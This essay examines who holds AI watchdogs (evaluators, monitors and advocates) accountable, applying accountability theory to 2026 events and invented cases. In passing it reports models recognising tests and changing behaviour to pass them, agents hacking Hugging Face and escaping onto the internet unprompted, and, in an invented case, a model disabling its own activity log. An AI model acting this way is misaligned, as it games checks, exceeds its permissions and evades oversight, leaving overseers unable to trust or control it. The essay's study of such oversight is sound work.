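# Accountability of civil-society watchdogs that audit or lobby on AI developers

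## The watchdogs of AI companies and how they can do wrong

AI watchdogs are non-governmental organisations that test AI systems, monitor the companies that build them, or campaign for rules on those companies. Most are small nonprofits. They exist because outsiders know little about the most advanced systems beyond what developers choose to disclose, and because governments have so far put few binding rules on developers. Reporters and legislators who want a second opinion on a company's safety claims often go to a watchdog.

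The word "watchdog" covers three kinds of work. Evaluators test AI systems or company practices, often with access the company grants. Monitors grade or investigate companies from outside, using public or leaked information. Advocates lobby, campaign or litigate for rules. Some organisations do more than one.

### Evaluators

The best-known evaluator is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR says it aims to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) are on track to lose control of them. It began by measuring what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous research. More recently it has studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Apollo Research and Transluce do related work. Apollo is to examine whether models from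 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would catch them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.

An evaluation usually starts with a set of questions or staged scenarios. Researchers put them to the system and analyse the responses, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure ability, such as skill at hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the company's safety procedures. The developer decides how to respond to the results. If its model is worryingly good at biology, it can make the model refuse certain requests. If the model lies, it may disclose the problem or postpone the release.

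Evaluators are fairly modest about what their results prove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about settings other than the one tested. Others worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. A careful evaluator can therefore still clear a dangerous system. Holding evaluators accountable requires distinguishing that kind of error from carelessness, which is hard to do from outside.

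Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. An evaluator in that position can do little else except withdraw.

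### Monitors and advocates

Monitors can assess AI companies without anyone's permission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six domains. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, came first overall with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also concluded that four of the largest developers, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

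The Midas Project compares what AI companies promised with what they did. In early 2025 it rated developers on the safety commitments they had made at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in 2024, and found that they fell short. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* announced the findings. The Midas Project also campaigns, so it is partly an advocate. An outside monitor like this has no access to lose, but it has fewer ways than an insider to find out whether a leaked document is genuine or out of date.

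Advocates try to shape the rules for AI companies. In June 2025, Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed that governments license private bodies, which it called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives, with IVOs as a key provision. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC (2026) that the group had helped draft the bill. California's governor has since signed two bills involving IVOs, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

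Advocates also argue in public, and the companies sometimes answer. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged that he did so "at length and with substance".

A watchdog can publish, persuade, bargain for access and help write a law, but it has no power to demand documents, question staff under oath, stop a release or fine anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

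Watchdogs can do significant harm despite having little formal power, because their influence depends on other people believing them. A hospital may cancel a contract because of a watchdog's accusation, or install a system because an evaluator cleared it, even if the watchdog has no authority over the hospital. A false claim can do more damage when more people rely on the watchdog, and many more people began to rely on evaluators in the autumn of 2026.

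### The events of autumn 2026

The change followed a series of accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software, without anyone telling them to. Researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which rogue agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help reconstruct how its agents had escaped into the open internet, and METR took no payment for the work.

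On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that the whole industry should slow down. Its first of three steps was embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators would work permanently inside each leading AI company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his reason for starting there: laws take time, companies can set voluntary standards together in the meantime, and that process should go better if embedded evaluators can verify what each company does. He committed Anthropic to the step at once and promised the evaluators a right to publish without its editorial control.

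The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the proposal was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Financial Express, *We must slow the pace*, 2026).

Next, on 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a short document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control. Each company is to run internal controls on its models, and an internal team is to check that they work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. The reports go to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure that any problems are fixed.

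This was a marked shift for an administration whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The commitment was also soft. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the firms for policing themselves, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The text contains no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) notes that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

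AI companies have begun to arrange for outside assessment. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers complained that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised, in part because some assessors could speak freely only to employees OpenAI had approved (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In early December, the six signatories of the accord agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

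The organisations this plan relies on are tiny compared with the companies. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race to become one of the accepted evaluators, in which some White House officials and AI executives objected that existing groups were too close to the companies.

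A few years ago, a flawed report from an evaluator would mostly have embarrassed the evaluator. Under the accord, the report goes to the board committee responsible for getting problems fixed, and the White House can cite it as a reason not to pursue regulation. Few other outsiders will have seen enough to notice the mistakes.

### Five cases of misconduct

Watchdogs can go wrong in different ways, and a theory of accountability that works for one may be useless for another. The following cases are invented.

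1. The false alarm. A monitor with four staff announces that a developer secretly trained its chatbot on the records of 200,000 hospital patients. The claim rests on one leaked spreadsheet, which came from a different company and which nobody at the monitor checked. By the time the monitor publishes a correction, three weeks later, the developer has lost a contract worth $30 million.

2. The false reassurance. An evaluator reports that an AI agent for running water-treatment plants is safe, having skipped a third of the tests in its own plan to meet the release date. Two months later the agent puts the wrong dose of chemicals into a town's supply and 40 residents fall ill. None of them has ever heard of the evaluator.

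3. The hidden funder. An advocate campaigns for a state law that would force one developer to withdraw its main product. Two thirds of the advocate's $3 million budget comes from an investor with a large stake in that developer's chief rival, and the advocate tells neither the legislators nor its own supporters.

4. The dropped finding. An evaluator discovers that a model switched off its own activity log in 3 of 100 trials. The company hints that it is reconsidering next year's access, and the evaluator's director removes the finding from the published report. Every sentence that remains is true.

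5. The leak. An embedded evaluator copies the design of a developer's unreleased model and passes it to a friend at a rival firm, which saves a year of research. The design reveals no danger to the public, so the evaluator cannot claim to have blown a whistle.

The pressures behind these cases are real. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC the worry of an auditor about to publish something unfavourable: "Is my business going to dry up?" An evaluator who has that worry and only four days for the work has a motive to leave out a finding, and can blame the deadline for missing one. The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, and from their leaders, to avoid the suspicion that the hidden funder would justify.

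Companies already plan for leaks. Anthropic by default keeps the architecture of its models from METR's embedded team because evaluators may also work for other firms, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But people in the industry do not always agree on what counts as a leak. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The invented leak is deliberately one that nobody could mistake for a warning, so it avoids this dispute.

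The cases differ most in who gets hurt and whether the injured party would know whom to blame. The false alarm and the leak each harm a company that has lawyers and strong reason to complain. The residents who drank the water suffered the most serious injury, and they never dealt with the evaluator. A hidden funder misleads a whole legislature, but it is hard to name anyone besides the targeted developer who could show a loss. The dropped finding may never come to light, since only the company and the evaluator know of it and both gain from silence.

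### The question

The Just Security essay *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, calls for a layer of AI oversight that is "answerable only to the public interest". That layer includes civil-society watchdogs. The demand for independence from companies and governments is attractive, but it doesn't fully explain who keeps the watchdogs honest. Some person or body still has to read their reports, dismiss their directors or cancel donations to them on the public's behalf.

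Three theories suggest who might hold watchdogs accountable. In the legal theory, courts and public authorities hold them to formal rules and can make them pay money or stop an activity. In the reputational theory, donors, peers, journalists and the public can withdraw the trust that watchdogs depend on. In the institutional theory, somebody can discipline or exclude a watchdog through standing arrangements such as boards, codes, contracts, accreditation and licences.

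The law may well be enough to hold a watchdog accountable in some of the five cases. It is harder to say whether anyone can hold one accountable for misconduct that no court would penalize.

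## What accountability is and how it differs from legal liability

Accountability began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. Now citizens demand accounts from the authorities instead. According to Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, people use the word for almost anything they admire in an organisation, from openness to efficiency, which makes it hard to establish whether a given organisation is accountable. Used this loosely, the word could apply to a watchdog just because it was honest and well run, even if nobody checked on it.

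### Three definitions

Political scientists define accountability more narrowly. The most demanding definition comes from Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2004), which discusses states, corporations and NGOs. Under this definition, one party is accountable to a second when the second has the right to hold the first to a set of standards, judge whether it has met its responsibilities, and impose sanctions if it has not. People must also generally accept the standards and the authority of both parties, the first to exercise its particular powers and the second to call it to account.

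The board of the hypothetical evaluator that skipped a third of its tests on a water-treatment agent could hold the evaluator accountable in this sense. The evaluator wrote the test plan, so it can hardly reject it as a standard. The board has recognised authority over the director and can dismiss the director for ignoring the plan.

Bovens describes a similar relation from the side of the party that gives the account. An actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a person or body such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because "sanctions" suggests fines and court orders. In many countries an ombudsman has no formal power to punish anyone, yet often secures redress for people who complain. An audit office can expose waste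 but has to rely on parliament to press the minister. Consequences can also be informal. Bad publicity ruined the public image and career of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism and corruption.

Andreas Schedler's definition of accountability has two parts, answerability and enforcement. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (Keohane, 2003) quotes his definition, under which A is accountable to B when A must inform B about its actions and decisions, justify them, and "suffer punishment in the case of eventual misconduct".

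On all three definitions, an accountable watchdog ordinarily faces somebody who can question it and penalise it in some way for a bad answer, though Schedler is willing to drop one of these two parts. The definitions differ on whether that somebody needs a recognised right to do so. Grant and Keohane require one, while Bovens requires only that the watchdog be under some obligation to answer, even an informal or self-imposed one.

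### Ideas that people confuse with accountability

Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for accountability, though the two are often confused. His reason is that a government that opens its files gives courts and reporters material to work with, but nobody in particular has to examine it. Similarly, an advocacy group could publish its full list of donors and still be accountable to no one if no legislator or supporter ever looked at the list or could do anything about it.

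Legitimacy concerns whether an organisation has an accepted right to its power. Grant and Keohane observe that radical critics of the World Bank often speak of accountability when they really object to the Bank having such power at all. Someone who thinks an unelected nonprofit should not be drafting AI law has the same kind of objection, and a better audit of the nonprofit's accounts will not satisfy them. Legitimate power can also be unaccountable. Keohane points out that the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory has the people's authority to act for them but does not answer to them.

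Accountability works after a decision takes effect, while checks and balances work beforehand by requiring several parties to agree to it. In Grant and Keohane's example from the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check, and impeachment, which deals with an official's past conduct, is an accountability mechanism. An AI company that had to approve an evaluator's report before publication would be acting as a check. In practice the two overlap somewhat, because people who expect a penalty later may behave better now.

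Coercion is punishment without agreed standards or an accepted process. NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 may have been a response to abuses by Slobodan Milošević, then president of Yugoslavia, but Grant and Keohane class it as punishment by force. They count his later trial in The Hague as legal accountability. He faced both over his conduct in power, so the gravity of that conduct does not distinguish coercion from accountability. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, adds that al-Qaeda's potential victims cannot hold it accountable, because the two sides lack even a common language for right and wrong. AI companies and their watchdogs are much better placed for accountability because, although they quarrel constantly, they share terms such as accuracy, confidentiality and conflict of interest (a tie of money, career or friendship that could bias a judgement or reasonably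 appear to).

### Having to answer and being liable

Liability is harder to separate from accountability, because the most familiar way to hold someone accountable is to take them to court. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), the legal philosopher R. A. Duff starts from the difference between having to answer for something and being liable for it.

*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a driver who hits a parked car and tells the owner. The owner should not blame the driver straight away, but can expect an explanation, and can criticise a driver who shrugs and walks off. Swerving to avoid a child would be a good explanation, as would steering that failed despite conscientious maintenance. If the driver swerved to avoid a snail, or had never had the steering checked, the owner may fairly blame the driver.

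Duff calls this second stage liability, and uses the word for deserved blame as well as criminal conviction. Lawyers usually use it more narrowly to mean a duty, enforceable in court, to pay or suffer punishment for a wrong. Someone can owe an answer, and deserve blame for a bad one, without being liable in that narrower sense.

The duty to answer also begins earlier than liability does. In ordinary life we expect an explanation from anyone who causes harm, even by innocent accident. A criminal defendant normally doesn't have to explain anything until the prosecution has proved both the act and a guilty state of mind. Some British statutes are exceptions, such as the Food Safety Act 1990, under which a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food commits an offence unless she can prove that she took all reasonable precautions. She knows what happened in the shop, so she has to explain it, and the prosecutor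 doesn't have to reconstruct it.

Something similar would make sense for evaluators, even outside the courts. Outsiders can seldom tell an honest error from carelessness, so whenever a system that an evaluator cleared goes on to hurt people, they can reasonably expect the evaluator to explain, without first having to show that it did anything wrong. The evaluator has the test records and, if it kept to its plan, can produce them and escape blame, which the evaluator in the water-treatment case could not do.

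Accountability is also owed to particular people or bodies. Duff's *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* describes responsibility as a relation in which a person is responsible for something, to a person or body, within a practice that they share. An academic owes students and colleagues an account of her teaching but not of her religious or political opinions. By the same reasoning, an AI company can demand to know what an embedded evaluator did with its model designs, but not how the evaluator votes. A watchdog may owe an explanation to people who gave it money or authority, or to people its work affects, and those two groups can want very different things.

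### Seven mechanisms

Courts are only one way to call an organisation to account. Grant and Keohane (2005) list seven accountability mechanisms in world politics, and identify who judges in each and the consequences of an unfavourable judgement. Most have a rough equivalent among AI watchdogs, and each equivalent falls under the legal, reputational or institutional theory, or between two of them.

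| Mechanism | Who judges | Cost of a bad judgement | Equivalent for an AI watchdog | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of the organisation | Lost career opportunities | A director dismisses a careless researcher | Institutional |
| Supervisory | States, over international bodies | Restraints on action, loss of office | A board removes the director | Institutional |
| Fiscal | Funders | A smaller budget | A foundation declines to renew a grant | Institutional where a grant agreement sets terms, otherwise reputational |
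| Legal | Courts | Anything from reduced authority to criminal penalties | A court orders the watchdog to pay damages | Legal |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital becomes dearer or unavailable | Clients stop commissioning evaluations | Reputational |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Weaker ties and less support from others | Other watchdogs refuse to work with it | Reputational, or institutional where peers enforce a code |
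| Public reputational | Peers and the general public | Diffuse loss of reputation, prestige and self-esteem | Reporters stop quoting it | Reputational |

An earlier list by Keohane also included elections. The later list omits them as irrelevant to today's global institutions, and watchdogs aren't elected either.

These mechanisms overlap. Grant and Keohane concede that reputation plays a part in all seven, since boards and funders also consider what others think. They reserve the last category for cases where a widely known reputation has an effect even without the other mechanisms. A foundation that drops a watchdog after reading about it in the newspaper could reasonably go in either the fiscal row or the bottom row.

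Their example of peer accountability involves a campaigning group's false alarm. In 1995 Greenpeace fought Shell's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation, by sinking it in the Atlantic. Greenpeace alleged that 5,000 tons of oil were on board, vastly more than Shell's estimate. After a media campaign that badly hurt Shell's reputation, Greenpeace had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent marine certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's figure. This finding mattered because other organisations and supporters could take it into account when they next heard from Greenpeace.

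The table has no row for one important sanction, an AI company's ability to end an evaluator's access. The company is neither the evaluator's superior nor, in many cases, its funder, but access works rather like money because an evaluator cannot do much without it. Whether ending access amounts to accountability depends on what the two sides had agreed. Grant and Keohane give the example of nineteenth-century tariff negotiations, in which states could frustrate one another's aims but were not accountable to one another because they had taken on no prior obligations. If an evaluator has signed a contract with rules about secrecy and conduct, the company can judge it by those rules, and the mechanism is institutional. Without any such undertaking, the two sides are only bargaining, and ending access is not a form of accountability.

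### The argument for accountability without liability

The case that a watchdog can be accountable even where no court would make it pay has four premises.

1. Accountability requires the possibility of a sanction.
2. The sanction does not have to be a legal one.
3. Watchdogs depend on money, access and trust, and other people can withdraw these.
4. Those people find out enough about a watchdog's conduct to judge it, and they judge it by accepted standards.

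If all four are true, a watchdog can be accountable without being liable. That doesn't show how accountable it is, and Keohane treats accountability as a matter of degree. The people who demand an account may not know what to ask for or may not get everything they ask for, and their sanctions may not change anything. Sanctions also tend to harm whoever imposes them. A company that dismisses an evaluator for leaking loses the evaluator's work, and outsiders may suspect that the company had something to hide.

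How far watchdogs depend on other people, and how much those people know about them, are questions of fact. Answering them requires knowing who pays the watchdogs, what companies can deny them, and who notices their mistakes. The two claims about sanctions concern what accountability is, and both have serious critics.

### Is it enough to answer?

Schedler regards accountability as a "radial" concept that need not always include a sanction, as Fernandez Torne (2017) explains in *Truth Commissions and the Accountability Relationships They Generate*. The standard example has both answerability and enforcement, but secondary examples can lack one of them and still count as accountability. On this view, the monitor that wrongly accused a developer of training on hospital records could be accountable simply by explaining fully and publicly how the mistake happened.

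An explanation like that would help the developer clear its name and give readers what they need to decide whether to believe the monitor next time. The developer might prefer that explanation to seeing the monitor lose a grant.

Bovens nevertheless insists that some sanction be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information without commitment. A monitor that gives a good explanation need not be punished, but if a bad one could have no consequences, only conscience would stop the monitor from falling silent when questions became awkward. Keohane's extreme case is Stalin, who was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature. A member who demanded an account from him would soon have been killed. It would have been absurd to call Stalin accountable to the legislature, even if he had given it many speeches explaining his policies.

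Bovens's version of the requirement is too broad, though, because he counts having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a possible consequence. If answering questions is a penalty, then everyone who answers has already suffered one, and the demand for a possible sanction no longer excludes anything. It would be better to count only consequences that follow an adverse judgement. The press conference, however unpleasant, is then part of giving the account, and the sanction is whatever happens if the answers are poor, such as a donor leaving or the board replacing the director.

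With that repair, the premise that accountability requires a possible sanction looks right. Schedler could correctly reply that this is partly a decision about how to use a word, but the decision matters in practice. On Schedler's looser usage, a watchdog that publishes thoughtful replies to its critics will look accountable even when no critic can sanction it, and that is the situation that worries people about watchdogs.

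### When is a sanction only pressure?

Sanctions outside the law can clearly hurt. When activists attacked Nike in the late 1990s over its contractors' sweatshops, the company had not necessarily broken any law, but it was vulnerable to a boycott because it had a brand to protect. US Supreme Court justices serve for life, nobody can cut their pay, and they have no superiors. But they have to justify their decisions in writing, and Keohane thinks a devastating critique of an opinion can be a sanction on the justice who wrote it. This sanction is rather weak because a justice who ignores the critics keeps both the job and the power, while a watchdog facing equally devastating criticism may lose both.

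Hurting someone is not the same as holding them accountable. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, treats accountability as one of several ways to limit power. Others include economic pressure, public shame and violence. In a later article, Lindberg complains that defining accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum obscures how it differs from other constraints. If Lindberg is right, donors who leave and reporters who stop calling may well restrain a watchdog without necessarily holding it accountable.

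Keohane's 2003 article describes accountability as a relation in which someone claims a right to influence another party, and actually has that influence, while the other party keeps significant discretion. Keohane accepts that almost every organisation is accountable to some extent by that test. The test is too broad to help with watchdogs, because anyone who wants to pressure one can claim a right to do so. An AI company could threaten a watchdog to get an embarrassing result removed, and the threat would count as accountability if the company called the result irresponsible.

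Grant and Keohane's stricter definition does better, as the invented cases of the dropped finding and the leak show. If the developer ends the access of the evaluator who leaked its design, the penalty is much the same as the one the other company hinted at before the director cut a true result. But someone who works inside a company accepts a duty to keep its designs confidential, and hardly anyone would deny the company's authority to expel a person who broke that duty. No accepted standard forbids an evaluator to report that a model switched off its own activity log. Ending access over the leak is therefore accountability, whereas threatening to end it over the finding is pressure, which in this case produces the misconduct.

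Donors can withdraw funding for legitimate or illegitimate reasons. A foundation that paid for accurate research may fairly stop funding a monitor that published an accusation without checking it. If the foundation stops because the monitor criticised a company in which its founder owns shares, it is trying to use its money to silence criticism. The donor is usually free to give its money elsewhere in either case, so the freedom to withhold something does not by itself give a person the authority to judge.

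Public opinion is harder to classify as a form of accountability, because people need no authority to stop believing a watchdog, and the public is not a body to which a watchdog reports. Bovens has doubts about this sort of accountability even for public agencies, since interest groups and citizens' panels often lack the power to judge or sanction, and many are not clearly defined bodies with which an agency could have a debate. Grant and Keohane include the "diffuse public" among those who can hold others to account, which is hard to reconcile with their own demand for recognised authority. They recognise that the mechanism can fail, as it did before the Iraq war of 2003, when France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that an attack would be legitimate. The criticism had little effect because there was no firm consensus on what counted as legitimate, and the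 United States had military force and support at home.

A watchdog that publishes an accusation invites people to rely on it and implies that somebody checked it. Readers who believed a false accusation, and the developer it harmed, can then demand an explanation under a standard the watchdog set for itself. If they stop trusting the watchdog because it has no good explanation, the loss of trust comes reasonably close to meeting Grant and Keohane's conditions. It does not come close if people turn away because of a company's smear campaign or because they dislike the watchdog's politics. Non-legal sanctions can therefore count as accountability, but only when someone entitled to an explanation imposes them for breaching a standard that the watchdog accepted or that its field generally accepts. Donations fall and fewer reporters call in both cases, so an outsider has to find out why before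 concluding that anyone held the watchdog accountable.

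## To whom a watchdog answers and for whom it speaks

A watchdog that publishes a bad report owes somebody an explanation, but it isn't obvious whom. Grant and Keohane describe two models for choosing the account-holder, the party entitled to demand an account, judge it and impose a sanction. In the delegation model, the account-holders are those who entrusted an organisation with its power, while in the participation model they are the people its decisions affect.

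The models rest on different ideas of legitimate power. Defenders of delegation argue that neither wealth nor superior force gives anyone authority over others. In their view, authority must be granted for a purpose, and whoever holds it abuses it by straying from that purpose. Defenders of participation argue that people should have an equal say in decisions that affect them, because nobody else both knows your interests and cares about them as well as you do.

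A democratic election satisfies both models because the voters who hand over power also live with the results. At the World Bank, these are different groups. Governments created the Bank and fund it, and in Grant and Keohane's account, senior officials who badly antagonise the United States have to resign, as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz did. Under the delegation model, accountability is working properly here. The poor people who live with the Bank's policies have no comparable power, so campaigners who claim to speak for them call the Bank unaccountable, while Bank officials think the campaigners are unaccountable too.

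It is harder to say who delegates power to a watchdog. Activists usually found NGOs on their own initiative, so no outside body gave them power and remained responsible for checking how they use it. Grant and Keohane think donors come closest, at least when they are few and attentive. Koenig-Archibugi (2010), in *Accountability in transnational relations*, doubts that donors fit either model well, since someone who gives money to a relief agency may neither authorise its work nor feel the effects. The same is true of a monitor's funder. A foundation can pay the monitor's salaries, but it doesn't confer the right to grade OpenAI, which everyone already has. It has a narrower claim to ask whether the monitor spent the money on the careful work it promised.

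### An evaluator's account-holders

The delegation model has an awkward result for evaluators, because the company being evaluated gives the evaluator much of its power by granting access. Whether this entitles the company to judge the evaluator depends on the version of the model. In the principal-agent version, a delegate should do what the delegator wants, as an employee would. In the trustee version, a delegate has discretion and must serve the purpose of the office, even when the delegator dislikes the result. Grant and Keohane give the example of judges, who must defy the people who empowered them when obeying would distort the law.

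In the invented case of the dropped finding, a director cut a true result after the company hinted at ending access. The director did well as the company's agent but failed as a trustee, because the access was meant for finding out how the model behaves. Only the trustee version makes sense for evaluators, since it explains why a company may end access over a leak but not over an unwelcome result.

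Under the participation model, the residents who drank badly treated water have the strongest claim against the evaluator that cleared the system, but no way to press it. Michael Edwards, quoted in Rubenstein's *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), made the same complaint about the development NGOs that protested in Seattle over world trade. If their assumptions about trade prove wrong, he wrote, the harm will fall on farmers who have never heard of Christian Aid or Save the Children.

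But being affected can't be enough by itself. Grant and Keohane point out that that standard would entitle anyone who buys petrol to take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. It would also let a developer with a poor grade judge the monitor that gave it. The developer is entitled to accurate facts and a prompt correction, but giving it a say over the grade would defeat the purpose of grading. A sensible limit is that affected parties may demand that a watchdog follow its own standards, but not that it reach the conclusion they prefer. The residents' complaint is well within this limit, since they object only that the evaluator didn't run the tests it planned.

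### An advocate's account-holders

An advocate depends less on the companies and more on donors, members and lawmakers. Some organisations let their members elect the officers, which makes the officers accountable to them. Koenig-Archibugi notes that such elections need not be democratic, in the sense of giving an equal voice to everyone the result affects. An advocate with 2,000 members could answer to all of them and still ignore the millions of people who would live under the bill it lobbies for.

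Lawmakers are the clearest delegators. When they let an advocate draft part of a bill, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act did with Fathom, they lend the advocate some of their power. They can reject the draft or stop inviting the advocate, and they answer to voters for what they pass. Voters therefore have some indirect control over the advocate, but only to the extent that lawmakers can recognise a bad draft.

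An AI law affects the companies it regulates, their customers and anyone it is meant to protect. A large company can hire lobbyists to contest the bill. People who might someday be harmed by an unsafe system are scattered and mostly unaware of the bill, so advocates offer to speak for them.

### The objection that nobody elected them

In 2000 *The Economist* asked, "Who elected Oxfam?", and critics can ask the same about any group that helps write AI law. The objection behind this question has four premises.

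1. An advocate that shapes AI law speaks for the public.
2. Anyone who speaks for the public needs its authorisation and must answer to it.
3. Only an election can provide both.
4. Nobody elected the advocate.

If all four premises hold, the advocate has no right to speak for the public, and lawmakers are mistaken to treat it as the public's voice. The fourth premise is plainly true, but the others are less secure. The argument hardly applies to evaluators, who are unelected, as laboratories are, but claim to measure accurately rather than to speak for anyone. Company lobbyists are also unelected, although a critic could fairly answer that they seldom claim to represent the public.

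Laura Montanaro rejects the third premise in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, starting from a principle common to most democratic theories, that people whom a collective decision may affect should have some say in it. Elections often fall short of this because electoral districts leave out many of those people. For example, a Californian law on AI companies could affect users in Ohio and Kenya, who have no vote in California. An unelected group can identify such people as a constituency and mobilise them, and they can authorise, guide and sanction it in ways other than voting.

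Montanaro doesn't think every self-appointed representative manages this. An advocacy group working on AI that organised hospital patients, and dropped a demand when they objected, would have a fair claim to speak for them. A group with a few wealthy donors and a favourable opinion poll would have a much weaker claim, because the people who answered the poll cannot instruct the group and most of them don't know it exists.

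Rubenstein thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, by making representation the test. Critics who accuse an NGO of representing people badly must first show that it represents them at all, and most NGOs deny that they do. In a survey Rubenstein cites, fewer than 10% of the NGOs examined claimed to speak for the global South or its organisations. Theorists can't settle the matter, since they disagree about whether representation depends on what a group claims, what it does or what its audience believes. An AI advocacy group could just as easily deny that it represents anyone, by insisting that it only offered expert advice.

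Rubenstein would rather ask whether an NGO misuses its power to shape what coercive institutions do. The main example is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. It requires companies to show that the minerals in their products either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or did not contribute to the conflict there. Two NGOs, ENOUGH and Global Witness, wrote the section with John Prendergast of the International Crisis Group. Rubenstein says they also helped choose the speakers for the financial regulator's public discussion of the rules, although ENOUGH denied any part in the event.

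Academics and activists in both countries had warned that mining companies would leave Congo rather than comply, putting tens of thousands of miners out of work. They also argued that the minerals trade did little to drive the fighting. Rubenstein judges that the predictions largely came true, but ENOUGH disputes this.

The two NGOs displaced Congolese groups with a better claim to speak for the miners. If the critics were right, the NGOs also damaged the basic interests of poor people, which is the most serious misuse on Rubenstein's list. A third misuse is to build or keep the power to affect people's lives without any pressure to consider their interests. Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civil-society leader, was unhappy with both NGOs but ready to work with them because they were "very influential". The last misuse is to offer a weaker partner terms that it accepts only because past or present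 injustice has left it without better options.

Rubenstein based this list on two cases of international advocacy, but much of it applies to AI. A rich national advocate might pay a struggling patients' group to endorse a bill that the group did not help write. Displacement is the more likely danger, because AI bills are technical and lawmakers rely on whoever brings them a draft. It matters who besides Fathom the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act heard from, even if licensing private auditors turns out to be an excellent idea.

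Rubenstein's other case, an Oxfam campaign in Ghana, turned out better. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian NGOs reported that the national health insurance scheme might cover as few as 18% of Ghanaians, when official figures implied 62%. The insurance authority called the research sloppy, but after a public row it eventually changed its method and arrived at a much lower figure. Nobody had elected Oxfam, but Ghanaians who knew the subject could contest its claims, and none of them had to take its advice.

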